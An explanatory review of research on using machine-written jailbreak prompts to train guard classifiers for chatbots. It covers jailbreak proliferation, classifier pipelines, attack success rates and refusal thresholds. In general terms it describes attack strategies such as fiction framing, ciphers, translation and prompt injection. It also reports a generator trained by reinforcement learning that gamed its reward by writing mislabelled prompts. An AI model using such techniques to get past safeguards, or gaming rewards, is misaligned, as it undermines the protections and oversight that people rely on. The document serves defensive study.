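# Does a more capable generator produce better synthetic attacks for training safety classifiers?

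## The question and the terms it uses

A guard model is a classifier that reads a prompt to a language model, or the prompt together with the model's reply, and decides whether to block it. Companies that offer chatbots run guard models beside the main model to stop requests for help with weapons, malware and other serious harms. Guard models are trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless, and another language model often writes the harmful ones. Anyone who trains a guard model this way has to choose which model writes the attacks and how many to generate. A stronger model's attacks may make the guard harder to fool, or the same money may be better spent on more examples from a cheaper model. The main experiments on this question date from 2024.

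### Guard models, target models and jailbreaks

The target model is the language model that the guard protects. The guard is a separate, usually much smaller model. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes several guards, from Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion. The first reads only prompts, while the second also handles images.

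Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes the usual arrangement, in which the user's prompt goes through an input guard to the target model, and the reply goes through an output guard before the user sees it. Blocking a prompt at the input avoids running the target model. The output guard is meant to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products use only one of the two guards, and a single guard can also score the prompt and reply in one call.

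Large developers have moved towards that last design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described replacing the pair with a classifier that reads the reply in the context of the prompt, because testers had found attacks whose prompt and reply each looked harmless when read alone. To save compute, a smaller classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of all exchanges in one version, to a classifier that uses more compute. The classifiers were still trained on synthetic data.

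A guard is also only one layer of defense. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training of the target model and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once developers add classifiers, a harmful request has to get past several machine-learning systems instead of one.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit (the wording that gets past the model's safeguards) and a payload (the harmful request). The distinction is useful because an attacker can often keep the exploit and change the payload. Sharma and colleagues use the term "universal jailbreak" for an exploit that works for the vast majority of harmful questions in some domain, and they built their classifiers mainly to stop these.

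The usual score for a guarded system is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful output. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the rate from 86% to 4.4%. An ASR means little unless the reader knows which attacks the testers tried and who judged the output.

### Why the makers of guard models use synthetic attacks

A synthetic attack is a machine-written prompt meant to obtain harmful output. The generator is the language model that writes it. Developers use synthetic attacks as training data. They also train on jailbreaks written by people, but relying on those has several problems.

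The most useful attacks for training a classifier are the ones that get past it, and these are scarce because a decent classifier lets few through. Failed attempts accumulate by the hundred thousand. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight forbidden questions. Four got past them on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

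Real attacks also arrive late, since a defender can collect one only after somebody has used it. Piet and colleagues put together 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Another remedy, besides synthetic attacks, is to retrain the detector often. The same researchers retrained one every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, and kept its misses low as long as attacks changed gradually. They say the method fails when an attack is completely new.

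A handful of incident reports also will not give a developer examples across every forbidden topic, because each observed jailbreak is one exploit with one payload, in one language and one wording. Collecting more from live traffic costs money, since people have to label it, and privacy rules keep outside researchers from seeing most of it.

A generator can start from written rules or from an observed attack. Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand written rules, which listed permitted and forbidden content, into example conversations. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave a generator one or a few observed jailbreaks and had it write many variants, a technique they call jailbreak proliferation.

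### From one attack to a retrained guard

In an invented example, a broadcaster runs a chatbot for viewers of a weekly quiz programme. The chatbot has access to the answers to Friday's quiz but must not reveal them, so a small guard model checks each prompt for requests for them. On Monday a viewer gets an answer by putting the question inside a story. The guard lets the prompt through because its training set contains many blunt requests for answers but no stories. Staff find the exchange in the logs that afternoon.

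If they added only this prompt to the training set, the guard would probably block that story, and perhaps anything containing the same character's name, but let the next story through. So they give a generator the prompt and a list of the other things the chatbot must keep secret, and ask for new prompts that keep the strategy but change everything else. The generator returns a thousand prompts, with sea captains, bedtime tales and radio plays, targeting the history round, the music round and the tie-break. Some are duds. A few contain a story but no request for an answer, and others contain only a blunt request.

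The staff mix the thousand attacks with a thousand harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts are hard negatives, which look like attacks, such as a request for a short story about a nervous quizmaster. Without them the guard might learn to block fiction. The staff fine-tune the guard on the mixture, meaning they continue its training on the new examples, and then adjust its threshold so that it refuses no more harmless prompts than before. On Tuesday they test it on fresh story prompts and on the same trick in Welsh, which was not in the training data.

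This is close to what Peng and colleagues did, except for the subject and the hand-picked hard negatives. They generated 1,000 variants for each attack strategy, added an equal number of harmless prompts, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter guard model that read only the input, and set its threshold to keep the old refusal rate.

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic tested the technique on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack its classifiers. It split the prompts by date and trained a new classifier on synthetic variants of the earlier half, which took 30 to 40 minutes. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on some datasets, such as a set of hard biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and because both halves came from one testing campaign, the later attacks may have resembled the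 earlier ones more than future attacks will.

Developers now make repairs of this kind under some pressure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon reported a way around the Claude Fable 5 model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The announcement does not say whether synthetic attacks were used to train it.

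### Three senses of "more capable"

People who call one generator more capable than another may mean that it has more parameters, scores higher on a general benchmark, or writes better attacks.

Parameter count is the easiest measure to look up, and models with more parameters cost more to run, but the count doesn't show how a model's makers trained it. For this reason, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a study of machine-written text for training language models in general, tests size and model family separately. It compares five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and then six different families at roughly one billion parameters each.

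The usual general benchmark in this literature is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Peng and colleagues ranked their generators, which ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, by MMLU score. They noted that the score does not measure how varied a generator's output is, how closely the generator resembles the model behind the original attacks, or how strongly its harmlessness training restricts it.

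The remaining sense of "capable" is skill at writing attacks, by which I mean how reliably a generator produces prompts that follow the requested strategy, pursue the requested payload and work on the target model. Harmlessness training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, affects this skill a good deal.

 

A knowledgeable model can still be poor at generating synthetic attacks if it refuses to write the prompts. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by using a "helpful-only" model, which was optimised for helpfulness and not trained to refuse.

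Suppose the broadcaster tries two generators on its fiction attack and asks each for 1,000 variants. The figures are made up.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| MMLU score | 82% | 66% |
| Requests it declines | 600 | 20 |
| Variants that keep the strategy and get an answer out of the chatbot | 250 | 550 |

A is the more capable generator by size and exam score, but B produces more usable attacks. B writes 980 prompts, of which 550 work, while A agrees to write only 400, of which 250 work, so A's prompts are better on average. Size and exam score can also rank models differently, as when a recent small model beats an older large one on MMLU. A claim that capability does or does not help a guard is therefore hard to use without knowing which of these three measures it is based on.

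### Distinct examples and training steps

Data volume here means the number of distinct examples in the training set. It is easy to confuse with the amount of training, which is measured in steps. A training step is one update of the guard's parameters, made after running a small batch of examples through the guard. If a team collects ten times as many attacks and passes through the whole set once, the guard gets ten times as many examples and ten times as many updates, so an improvement could come from either.

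Peng and colleagues separated the number of distinct attacks from the length of training by repeating data. Their full training set held about 6,000 attacks for most target models and as many harmless prompts, in batches of 32, so one pass takes roughly 375 steps. To test a guard trained with fewer synthetic attacks, they repeated the smaller set until it matched the full one in size. With 100 variants per strategy instead of 1,000, the guard would train on each attack about ten times and still take roughly 375 steps. With no variants, it trained repeatedly on the observed jailbreak. Any difference in ASR between these guards therefore comes from the number of distinct attacks.

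Distinct examples can be very similar. A thousand stories that vary only in the captain's name would count as a thousand distinct examples, but training the guard on all of them would probably improve it little more than training it on the first few.

### Two expectations

One expectation is that a stronger generator writes more realistic and more varied attacks, so the guard learns more from each. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) calls it a common assumption that larger and more capable generators produce better training data. For guard models, the argument is roughly that a weak generator falls back on a few stock phrasings, and a guard trained on them may learn to spot the phrasings and miss the strategy. Some strategies also take skill to imitate. A request in cipher has to decode correctly, and an attack spread over several turns of conversation has to stay coherent.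 Peng and colleagues acknowledge many cases in which even their 70-billion-parameter generator failed to write a faithful variant.

The other expectation is that the guard's performance depends mainly on coverage. The observed jailbreak already contains the strategy, and the guard lacks examples of it across many topics and wordings, which a cheap generator can supply in bulk. *BeyondWeb* (2025), another study of general training data, gives a reason to think this might work: rephrasing a given text is much more constrained than writing from nothing, so small models may do it well, whereas a generator that has to supply the knowledge itself depends heavily on its size. Writing variants of a known attack looks more like rephrasing. Small models are also much cheaper to run. Running costs grow very roughly with parameter count, so one variant from a 405-billion-parameter model costs about as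 much as fifty from an 8-billion-parameter model, and a buyer using the smaller model can afford to discard many failed variants.

Results from neighbouring fields make both ideas plausible. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that text from an 8-billion-parameter generator worked better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter generator brought no further gain. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) varied generator size and data volume separately on ordinary language tasks. Larger generators helped with extracting relations from chemistry text but had an uneven effect on summarising scientific papers, while more data helped on all three tasks in the study. Neither study tested the resulting models against people trying to fool them, but guard models have to withstand such attempts.

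Whether generating more attacks can make up for a weak generator depends on how it fails. If it botches half its variants at random, generating twice as many is enough. But if it can never write a working cipher, or declines every request on some topic, those attacks will be missing even from a million samples, and only a different generator can supply them. The quality expectation also depends on a separate claim, that the attacks that best fool a target model are the most useful for training a guard.

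Two experiments can test whether quality or coverage matters more. The first uses a stronger generator but keeps the number of distinct attacks fixed. If quality matters more, ASR should fall clearly, especially on attacks unlike those in the training set. The second keeps the same generator and adds distinct attacks, which should produce the larger fall in ASR if coverage matters more. If both changes help, a developer with a fixed budget needs to know which one lowers ASR more for the same spending.

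## How synthetic attacks are produced, and where the generator's ability enters

The broadcaster in the invented example started from an attack a viewer had already made. Developers also build training sets before any attack has reached them, which takes more steps. They write a policy, choose seed examples, generate attacks and hard negatives, label the results, filter out failures, remove near-duplicates and balance the classes. Language models do much of this work, so the model that writes the attacks is only one of several whose ability can affect the guard.

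### Writing the policy

The generator works from a policy that specifies what the guard should block. Sharma and colleagues call their written rules a constitution. In the one for a guard against chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and producing restricted chemicals. A much longer harmless list covers school chemistry, cooking, soap and many other subjects. The harmless list is meant to prevent false alarms, which were a serious problem in an early prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For later classifiers, the team greatly expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of rewording. Those classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, though the longer list explains only part of the improvement.

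Some policies are far more detailed. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running code. The guard's policy defines 185 variants of risk, 160 in users' requests and 25 in models' replies. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), by contrast, can start from a single sentence, such as a rule that a customer-service bot must never disclose individual employees' GPS coordinates.

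Experts need time to write a detailed policy. If the model gets only a one-line rule, it has to work out how someone might break it, so its ability matters more. BARRED makes working this out a separate step. A model reads the rule and a few examples, proposes "dimensions" on which cases can differ, and lists several values for each. To get beyond the most obvious values, BARRED prompts the model for a probability distribution over answers instead of a single answer. The generator then writes each training item for one randomly chosen value. For a rule about customers who repeat the same message three times, one value was a message that swaps a word for its opposite, so it looks like a repetition but isn't one.

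Mazza and Levi trained guards on data made with different numbers of these values, using five random selections for each number. As the number grew, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, and the share of test items that a language model judged relevant to at least one value also rose. A moderate number of well-spread values seems to give most of the benefit.

### Choosing seeds

Seeds are examples given to the generator before it produces text. Peng and colleagues used observed jailbreaks. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used 500 harmless queries from the logs of one financial application at JPMorgan Chase and 250 from another. Mazza and Levi used 10 to 30 unlabelled examples per task. Real seeds keep the synthetic data close to what users write, but a generator that follows them closely will miss kinds of attack that nobody has tried yet. Without seeds, it can cover every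 risk in the policy if it is able to produce realistic cases.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches. In the first round, their generators wrote attacks from the risk definitions alone. In the second, they also received a first-round attack as an example. The team trained guards on each round separately and on both together, then scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags). On requests, the largest guard scored 96.70% after training on the first round, 96.58% after the second and 96.95% after both. The combined set was about twice the size of either round, so the small gain may come from the extra data. The example attacks were also machine-written, so the comparison doesn't show what real attacks would have added.

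### Writing the attacks

A developer can have one strong model write the examples, as Sharma and colleagues did. Their helpful-only model wrote requests across the constitution's categories, then harmful and harmless replies. The team then created more examples by changing the form of these while keeping their meaning, using methods such as translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. Separately, the team gave the model descriptions of known techniques, and it wrote new attacks with the earlier requests as payloads. For long or multi-turn attacks, it first wrote a template, which further calls to a model filled in.

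These tasks require different abilities. A model needs to know some chemistry to write a realistic request about purifying a restricted chemical, and it needs to know Thai well to translate that request. Ordinary software can apply a cipher without error. A developer who divides the work this way can use a generator that would fail if it had to produce the finished attack in one step. The team's scaling experiments varied the guard's size, the amount of training data and the number of transformations, but all used the same generation method.

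Another option is to generate attacks with many models. Li and colleagues used 74 open models and gave each one every risk definition, for a total of 11,840 prompts for requests and 1,850 for replies. Models with different training write differently, so the guard's training data should cover a wider range of wording. The weaker models produce more failures, which later steps have to remove. In the second round, which can produce millions of items, the team kept about 1,000 for each variant of risk and balanced them across models so that none dominated.

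On the team's own test of requests, the smallest resulting guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 94.88%, against 84.76% for the best of ten existing guards. The largest guard led its best rival by 12.2 points on that test, but by only 6.6 on a test adapted from five public benchmarks. The team acknowledges that building its own tests may have inflated its results. It reports no guard trained on the output of a single writer, or of only the strongest few, so the experiment cannot show whether 74 writers are better than one.

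A developer can also keep the generator and improve its instructions. In Fence, a second model, the discriminator, receives one real query and one synthetic query, labels each and explains its choice. An optimiser then rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the features that gave the synthetic queries away and keep those that misled the discriminator. The cycle repeats until the optimiser predicts little further gain or a set number of runs is complete. Lakara and colleagues also tried revising the discriminator's prompt, but the prompt drifted from separating real and synthetic queries to separating safe and harmful ones, so they kept the original.

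They then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter guard on data from the full process, and another on data from a single pass through the generator. They tested both on real queries labelled by people. For off-topic queries, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) was 0.66 with the full process and 0.45 with the single pass. For prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the system's instructions, the scores were 0.92 and 0.86.

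The single-pass guard's score of 0.45 is barely better than letting everything through, which would score about 0.44 on the off-topic test's 154 safe and 46 unsafe queries. The guard had therefore learned almost nothing useful for real queries. One possible reason is that all the harmful training examples were synthetic and all the harmless ones were real, so a guard could tell them apart by machine-like phrasing. That doesn't help when people write the harmful queries. Making the synthetic queries look real removes this shortcut. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 46 unsafe queries, but the gain came from better prompting. Lakara and colleagues don't name the generator or test another one.

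### Writing hard negatives

The harmless half of the training set can come from real queries, which are easy to get for a company that already has them and reflect what users ask, but few of them resemble attacks. Li and colleagues instead had each model write a risky item and a harmless one as a pair with similar wording. For example, an attack might tell an agent to ignore its instructions, while the matching harmless request asks it to ignore the previous question and change the subject. Because the same model writes both, the guard can't tell from the model's style which one is harmful.

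Using different models to write the two classes loses this advantage. In the Apple study *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) used safety-trained models to write safe queries and uncensored models to write unsafe ones. This avoids refusals, but a guard trained on the result may learn to recognise which type of model wrote a query rather than whether the query is safe.

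It is less clear how close a hard negative should come to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Mazza and Levi ask for borderline cases in both classes because classifiers get these wrong. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to check that harmless queries don't come so close to the boundary that their labels become unreliable. Developers can follow both recommendations if they can label borderline cases correctly, and much of the effort in BARRED goes into that labeling.

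### Labelling and verifying

The easiest way to label synthetic text is by the instruction given to the generator. If the developer asked for an attack, the result is labelled as an attack. BARRED chooses the label at random before the generator starts writing. Generators do not always follow instructions, though, so a harmless prompt may be labelled as an attack, which trains the guard to flag harmless prompts.

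BARRED checks each label through a debate. One model, the advocate, argues for the label and never changes its position. Two judges read the item and the advocate's argument and give their own verdicts, for up to two rounds. If both judges agree with the label in either round, the item goes into the training set. Otherwise, the generator receives their objections and rewrites the item for the same label. After a fixed number of failures, the system discards the item.

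In one example from the customer-service task, the generator had to write a conversation without a forbidden repetition. Its customer asked three questions about how adding or removing parts of a bet would change the payout. The judges split in both rounds because a reader could reasonably take the three questions as one question rephrased. The generator then replaced one of them with a question about cashing out. On another task, over 30% of 1,350 debates did not reach immediate agreement with the label.

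Mazza and Levi compared guards trained on 1,000 items per task with and without this procedure. On human-curated test items, the guard classified 85% correctly with the debate, 58% without any verification, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own output. On synthetic test items, the figures were 99%, 65% and 65%. The tests were designed to be balanced, so 58% is not far above guessing.

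This is the clearest result from any of these pipelines on where quality comes from. GPT-5-mini wrote the items throughout, and the procedure for checking them raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from the rewriting, which the comparison does not separate from the checking. Mazza and Levi give only one accuracy per method and test set, so readers cannot tell whether all four tasks benefited equally.

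The same experiments suggest that a guard can outperform the model that generated its training data. When Mazza and Levi prompted GPT-5-mini to detect health advice, it classified 73% of the human-curated test items correctly. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, reached 89% after fine-tuning on data that GPT-5-mini had generated and checked. On the other three tasks, the two models scored within two points of each other.

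A separate labeller is simpler than a debate. In SingGuard-NSFA, a 122-billion-parameter model labels each item and explains its reasoning, and the system discards any item whose label differs from the intended one. It repeats the check after translation, since translating a prompt can change its meaning. A 397-billion-parameter model then relabels the remaining items and removes any whose labels still disagree. The larger model may catch mistakes that the smaller one missed, but both belong to the Qwen3.5 family and may miss some of the same ones.

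Another way to check attacks is to send them to a model. Sharma and colleagues recommend confirming that each generated attack gets a harmful reply from a helpful-only model. This catches attacks that have lost their payload or become unintelligible, but it cannot show that an attack would get past a model with safeguards, because a helpful-only model has hardly any.

### Filtering, removing near-duplicates and balancing

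Some failures are easy to find. Even helpful-only models occasionally refuse or go off topic, and Sharma and colleagues use a prompted model to remove refusals. Li and colleagues also remove empty outputs, extremely short or long ones, and outputs that only repeat the generator's instructions.

Deciding how strictly to filter the rest is harder, because a stricter filter removes more errors but also some of the variety. Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attacks can make a classifier worse, though they base this on experience and have not fully tested it in controlled experiments.

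Results from Ilin and colleagues support strict filtering. They represented each query as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and kept only synthetic queries whose cosine similarity to real queries was at least 0.60 (1 means the same direction). On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, F1 rose from 0.55 with a million unfiltered queries to 0.77 with the smaller filtered set. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones, rose from 0.56 to 0.79. But the real queries used for comparison also came from ToxicChat, so the filter favoured training data that resembled the test. A filter like this could also remove new kinds of attack because they differ from the real queries.

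Li and colleagues find near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how many short fragments of text two items share. It is fast enough for millions of items but can miss a paraphrase that uses different words. They compare items only within each class, attack or harmless. Comparing across classes would delete pairs that differ by a few decisive words, which are the most useful hard negatives.

The last choice is the ratio of harmful to harmless items. Equal numbers, as in BARRED, give the guard many examples of both classes. But real traffic is mostly harmless, and extra harmless examples can teach the guard more of its variety. SingGuard-NSFA allows up to three negatives for each positive. Its fast mode has a separate small classifier for each broad type of risk. The one for prompt injection trains on 106,265 attacks, 88,400 hard negatives, 99,724 attacks of other types and 115,197 ordinary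 harmless items. The attacks of other types count as negatives because this classifier only has to recognise prompt injection.

### Five roles for a model

Across these steps, a pipeline can use models in five roles. Models can write the attacks, the replies (for guards that read replies) and the harmless prompts. A model can also serve as the labeller, which assigns each item a class, or the verifier, which checks the result. One model may fill all five roles, and some pipelines use people, existing data or a fixed rule for a role instead.

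| Pipeline | Attack writer | Reply writer | Source of harmless prompts | Labeller | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Helpful-only model | Same model | Same model and existing harmless data | The policy category or instruction sets the label | A prompted model removes refusals |
| Mazza and Levi | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | Random choice before writing | Two GPT-5-mini judges |
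| Li and colleagues | 74 open models | Same models | Same models | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters |
| Lakara and colleagues | Unnamed model | None | Real user queries | Synthetic queries count as unsafe | None for labels; the discriminator checks realism |

"A better generator" could therefore mean a change in any of these columns. If the broadcaster replaces a cheap model with a stronger one in all five roles, its guard may miss 10% of attacks instead of 20%. The stronger model may have written more varied stories. It may have removed some of the old "attacks" that contained no request for a quiz answer. Or it may have written better hard negatives, which reduced false alarms and let the staff set a stricter threshold that caught more attacks. Each explanation would justify paying for the stronger model in a different role, but the broadcaster can't tell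 from this one result which applies.

To find out, a study has to change the model in each role separately. With five roles, testing every combination of old and new models would take 32 training sets. Replacing one model at a time takes only six, including the original, but it misses improvements that depend on each other. For example, a model that writes subtler attacks may help only if the labeller is equally capable.

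Even a test that changes only the attack writer can give misleading results if the pipeline generates a fixed number of drafts and then filters them. A weaker writer would have more drafts rejected, leaving its guard with fewer training examples, so the comparison would mix the writer's ability with data volume. BARRED keeps the training set the same size by generating until it has enough accepted items, so a weaker writer would instead raise the bill. None of the four teams in the table reports an experiment that changed only the attack writer.

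### Training the generator against the guard

Developers can also train a generator to find a particular guard's weaknesses. Ilin and colleagues did this with a 300-million-parameter guard and a 7-billion-parameter generator. They trained the guard on three public datasets and measured its loss on each training example, which is high when the guard gives the correct label a low probability. They excluded the 20% of examples with the highest loss as likely errors, and from the rest they kept those with above-average loss. They fine-tuned the generator on these hard examples, had it write 10,000 new ones, and trained the guard further on them.

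They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a reward and adjusts itself to earn more. The reward for a text was the guard's loss on it relative to the rest of the batch, (r − m)/s, where r is the loss and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the losses in the batch. A penalty discouraged the generator from moving far from its previous version. With less constrained methods, the generator quickly collapsed when the rewards lacked variety. The guard's results on ToxicChat were as follows.

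| Examples added to the guard's training | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| From the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| From the generator after reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round of reinforcement learning | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Reinforcement learning did not help, and the second round clearly did damage. When Ilin and colleagues read the generated text, they found that the generator had learned to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. These mislabelled prompts earned high rewards because the guard classified them correctly, which did not match their labels. An independent labeller between the generator and the guard could have rejected many of them.

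The generator that was only fine-tuned on hard examples raised the guard's AUPRC on ToxicChat but lowered its F1. AUPRC depends only on how the guard ranks prompts, while F1 also depends on its threshold, so a guard can rank prompts better and still have a lower F1 until someone adjusts the threshold. On three other test sets, fine-tuning raised F1 by 2 to 3.5 points. All the generators compared were the same 7-billion-parameter model at different stages of training, so the effect of a larger one remains untested.

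## Measuring whether the guard model became more robust

Ilin and colleagues' guard ranked ToxicChat prompts better after training on the fine-tuned generator's examples, but its F1 fell, so whether it improved depends on the metric. Any claim that one generator's attacks make a better guard than another's also depends on the choice of test attacks, threshold, judge and number of attempts, each of which can change the result by more than the generator does.

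### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is a simple fraction:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The hard part is deciding what counts as a successful attack. A tester who has only the guard can count the attacks it lets through, while one who has the whole system can count how many of those also obtain harmful output. The second count is lower because the target model refuses or misunderstands some of the attacks that reach it. Suppose the broadcaster sends 1,000 story prompts to its quiz chatbot. The guard lets 300 through, and the chatbot reveals a quiz answer in response to 60 of those. The guard misses 30% of the attacks, but the ASR of the whole system is 6%.

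The share of attacks the guard misses and the attack success rate (ASR) can change separately. If a new guard blocks 200 of the 240 prompts that got through without obtaining an answer, the share it misses falls to 10%, while the ASR stays at 6%. This could easily happen with synthetic training data, because if the generator writes many prompts that wouldn't obtain an answer anyway, the guard learns to block those.

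*Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares jailbreak detectors that read a target model's internal state. It reports only how many attack prompts each detector catches, because a manual audit found that the labels in two common benchmarks did not reliably indicate usable harm. The paper's results therefore don't measure how much harmful output the detectors prevent.

Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but these figures measure the model and classifiers together. The company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. Without them, the model's own training stopped 14% of the attacks. The prompts all targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts that failed to get a harmful reply even from a helpful-only model. An attack succeeded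 if the reply answered the original question and covered at least a quarter of the topics found in an unguarded model's replies, including at least two harmful ones.

The same team also tested a sample of prompts from people it had paid to attack an earlier version. Only about 14% of these succeeded against a safety-trained model with no classifiers, and 16% against a helpful-only model. The team thinks many of the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers in place, the rate was 0.5%. The 0.5% and 4.4% rates come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show that one system is nearly nine times as robust as the other.

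ASR also depends on how many tries each attack gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually give the share of harmful goals achieved, and that researchers differ on how many attempts they allow per goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

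1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 98%. The numbers come from a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method got 392 replies per goal, from which a model picked the most promising, while the second got one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful questions with no jailbreak at all, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the questions. (Some of the questions were not very harmful. Of ten about political activities, the team judged that answering only one would clearly break the developer's policy.)

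### Giving both guards the same refusal rate

A guard model gives each prompt a score, and its owner chooses the score above which the guard blocks a prompt. Lowering this threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless prompts. A guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR has to be reported with the benign refusal rate.

Suppose the broadcaster retrains its guard on attacks from an expensive generator, and the ASR drops from 20% to 12% (all figures here are invented). The staff then notice that the new guard refuses 5% of harmless prompts, up from 1%, so they compare the ASR of both guards at each of those refusal rates.

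| Guard | Harmless prompts refused | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Old guard, usual threshold | 1% | 20% |
| New guard, as delivered | 5% | 12% |
| Old guard, lower threshold | 5% | 9% |
| New guard, higher threshold | 1% | 26% |

The old guard performs better than the new one at either refusal rate. The new guard looked better only because it blocked more of everything, and the staff could have gotten a larger improvement just by moving the old guard's threshold.

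Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the prompt and reply classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding three limits on false alarms. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The limit on single-turn WildChat prompts was 5%. They chose the thresholds using their jailbreak test data, so the results may look slightly better than they would on fresh attacks.

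A threshold that gives the right refusal rate on one set of prompts can give a very different rate on another. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold was meant to flag at most 0.1% of harmless prompts. The detector met that limit on the validation data, but one version flagged 6% on the test text. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. A developer should therefore measure the refusal rate again on traffic not used to set the threshold, and report the result.

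Low refusal rates are hard to measure. *Beyond AUROC* sets some thresholds on 200 harmless prompts, so at a 1% refusal limit, the threshold depends on the two highest-scoring prompts. Sharma and colleagues' increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate amounts to about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

### What AUPRC measures

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by evaluating the guard at every threshold. They start with one so high that the guard flags nothing, then gradually lower it, calculating precision and recall each time. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A perfect guard has an AUPRC of 1, and a guard that scores prompts at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the test set.

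A common way to calculate the area is to sort the prompts by score, find the precision at the position of each attack, and average the results. For example, suppose a test has four attacks and six harmless prompts. Guard A ranks three attacks first, then all six harmless prompts, then the last attack. Precision is 1 at each of the first three attacks and 4/10 at the last, so its AUPRC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.85. Guard B ranks two attacks first, then a harmless prompt, then the other two attacks. Its AUPRC is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8) ÷ 4, or about 0.89.

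Guard B has the higher AUPRC, but if the owner cannot accept any false alarms, A blocks three of the four attacks and B blocks only two. If the owner can accept one false alarm, B blocks all four and A still blocks three. AUPRC averages over thresholds that suit very different owners, including many that nobody would use. For a chatbot company that can refuse at most one harmless prompt in a thousand, only a small part of the curve matters.

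AUPRC can also diverge from ASR because it doesn't involve the target model, so an attack that would have failed anyway counts as much as one that works. The same guard's AUPRC also changes with the share of attacks in the test set, because precision depends on that share. At a threshold where a guard catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, its precision is 99% if the test set has equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, but about 7% if one prompt in a thousand is an attack.

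The two main experiments of 2024 can't be compared directly because Peng and colleagues report ASR, while HarmAug reports F1 and AUPRC. A two-point improvement in ASR has no fixed equivalent in F1 or AUPRC.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

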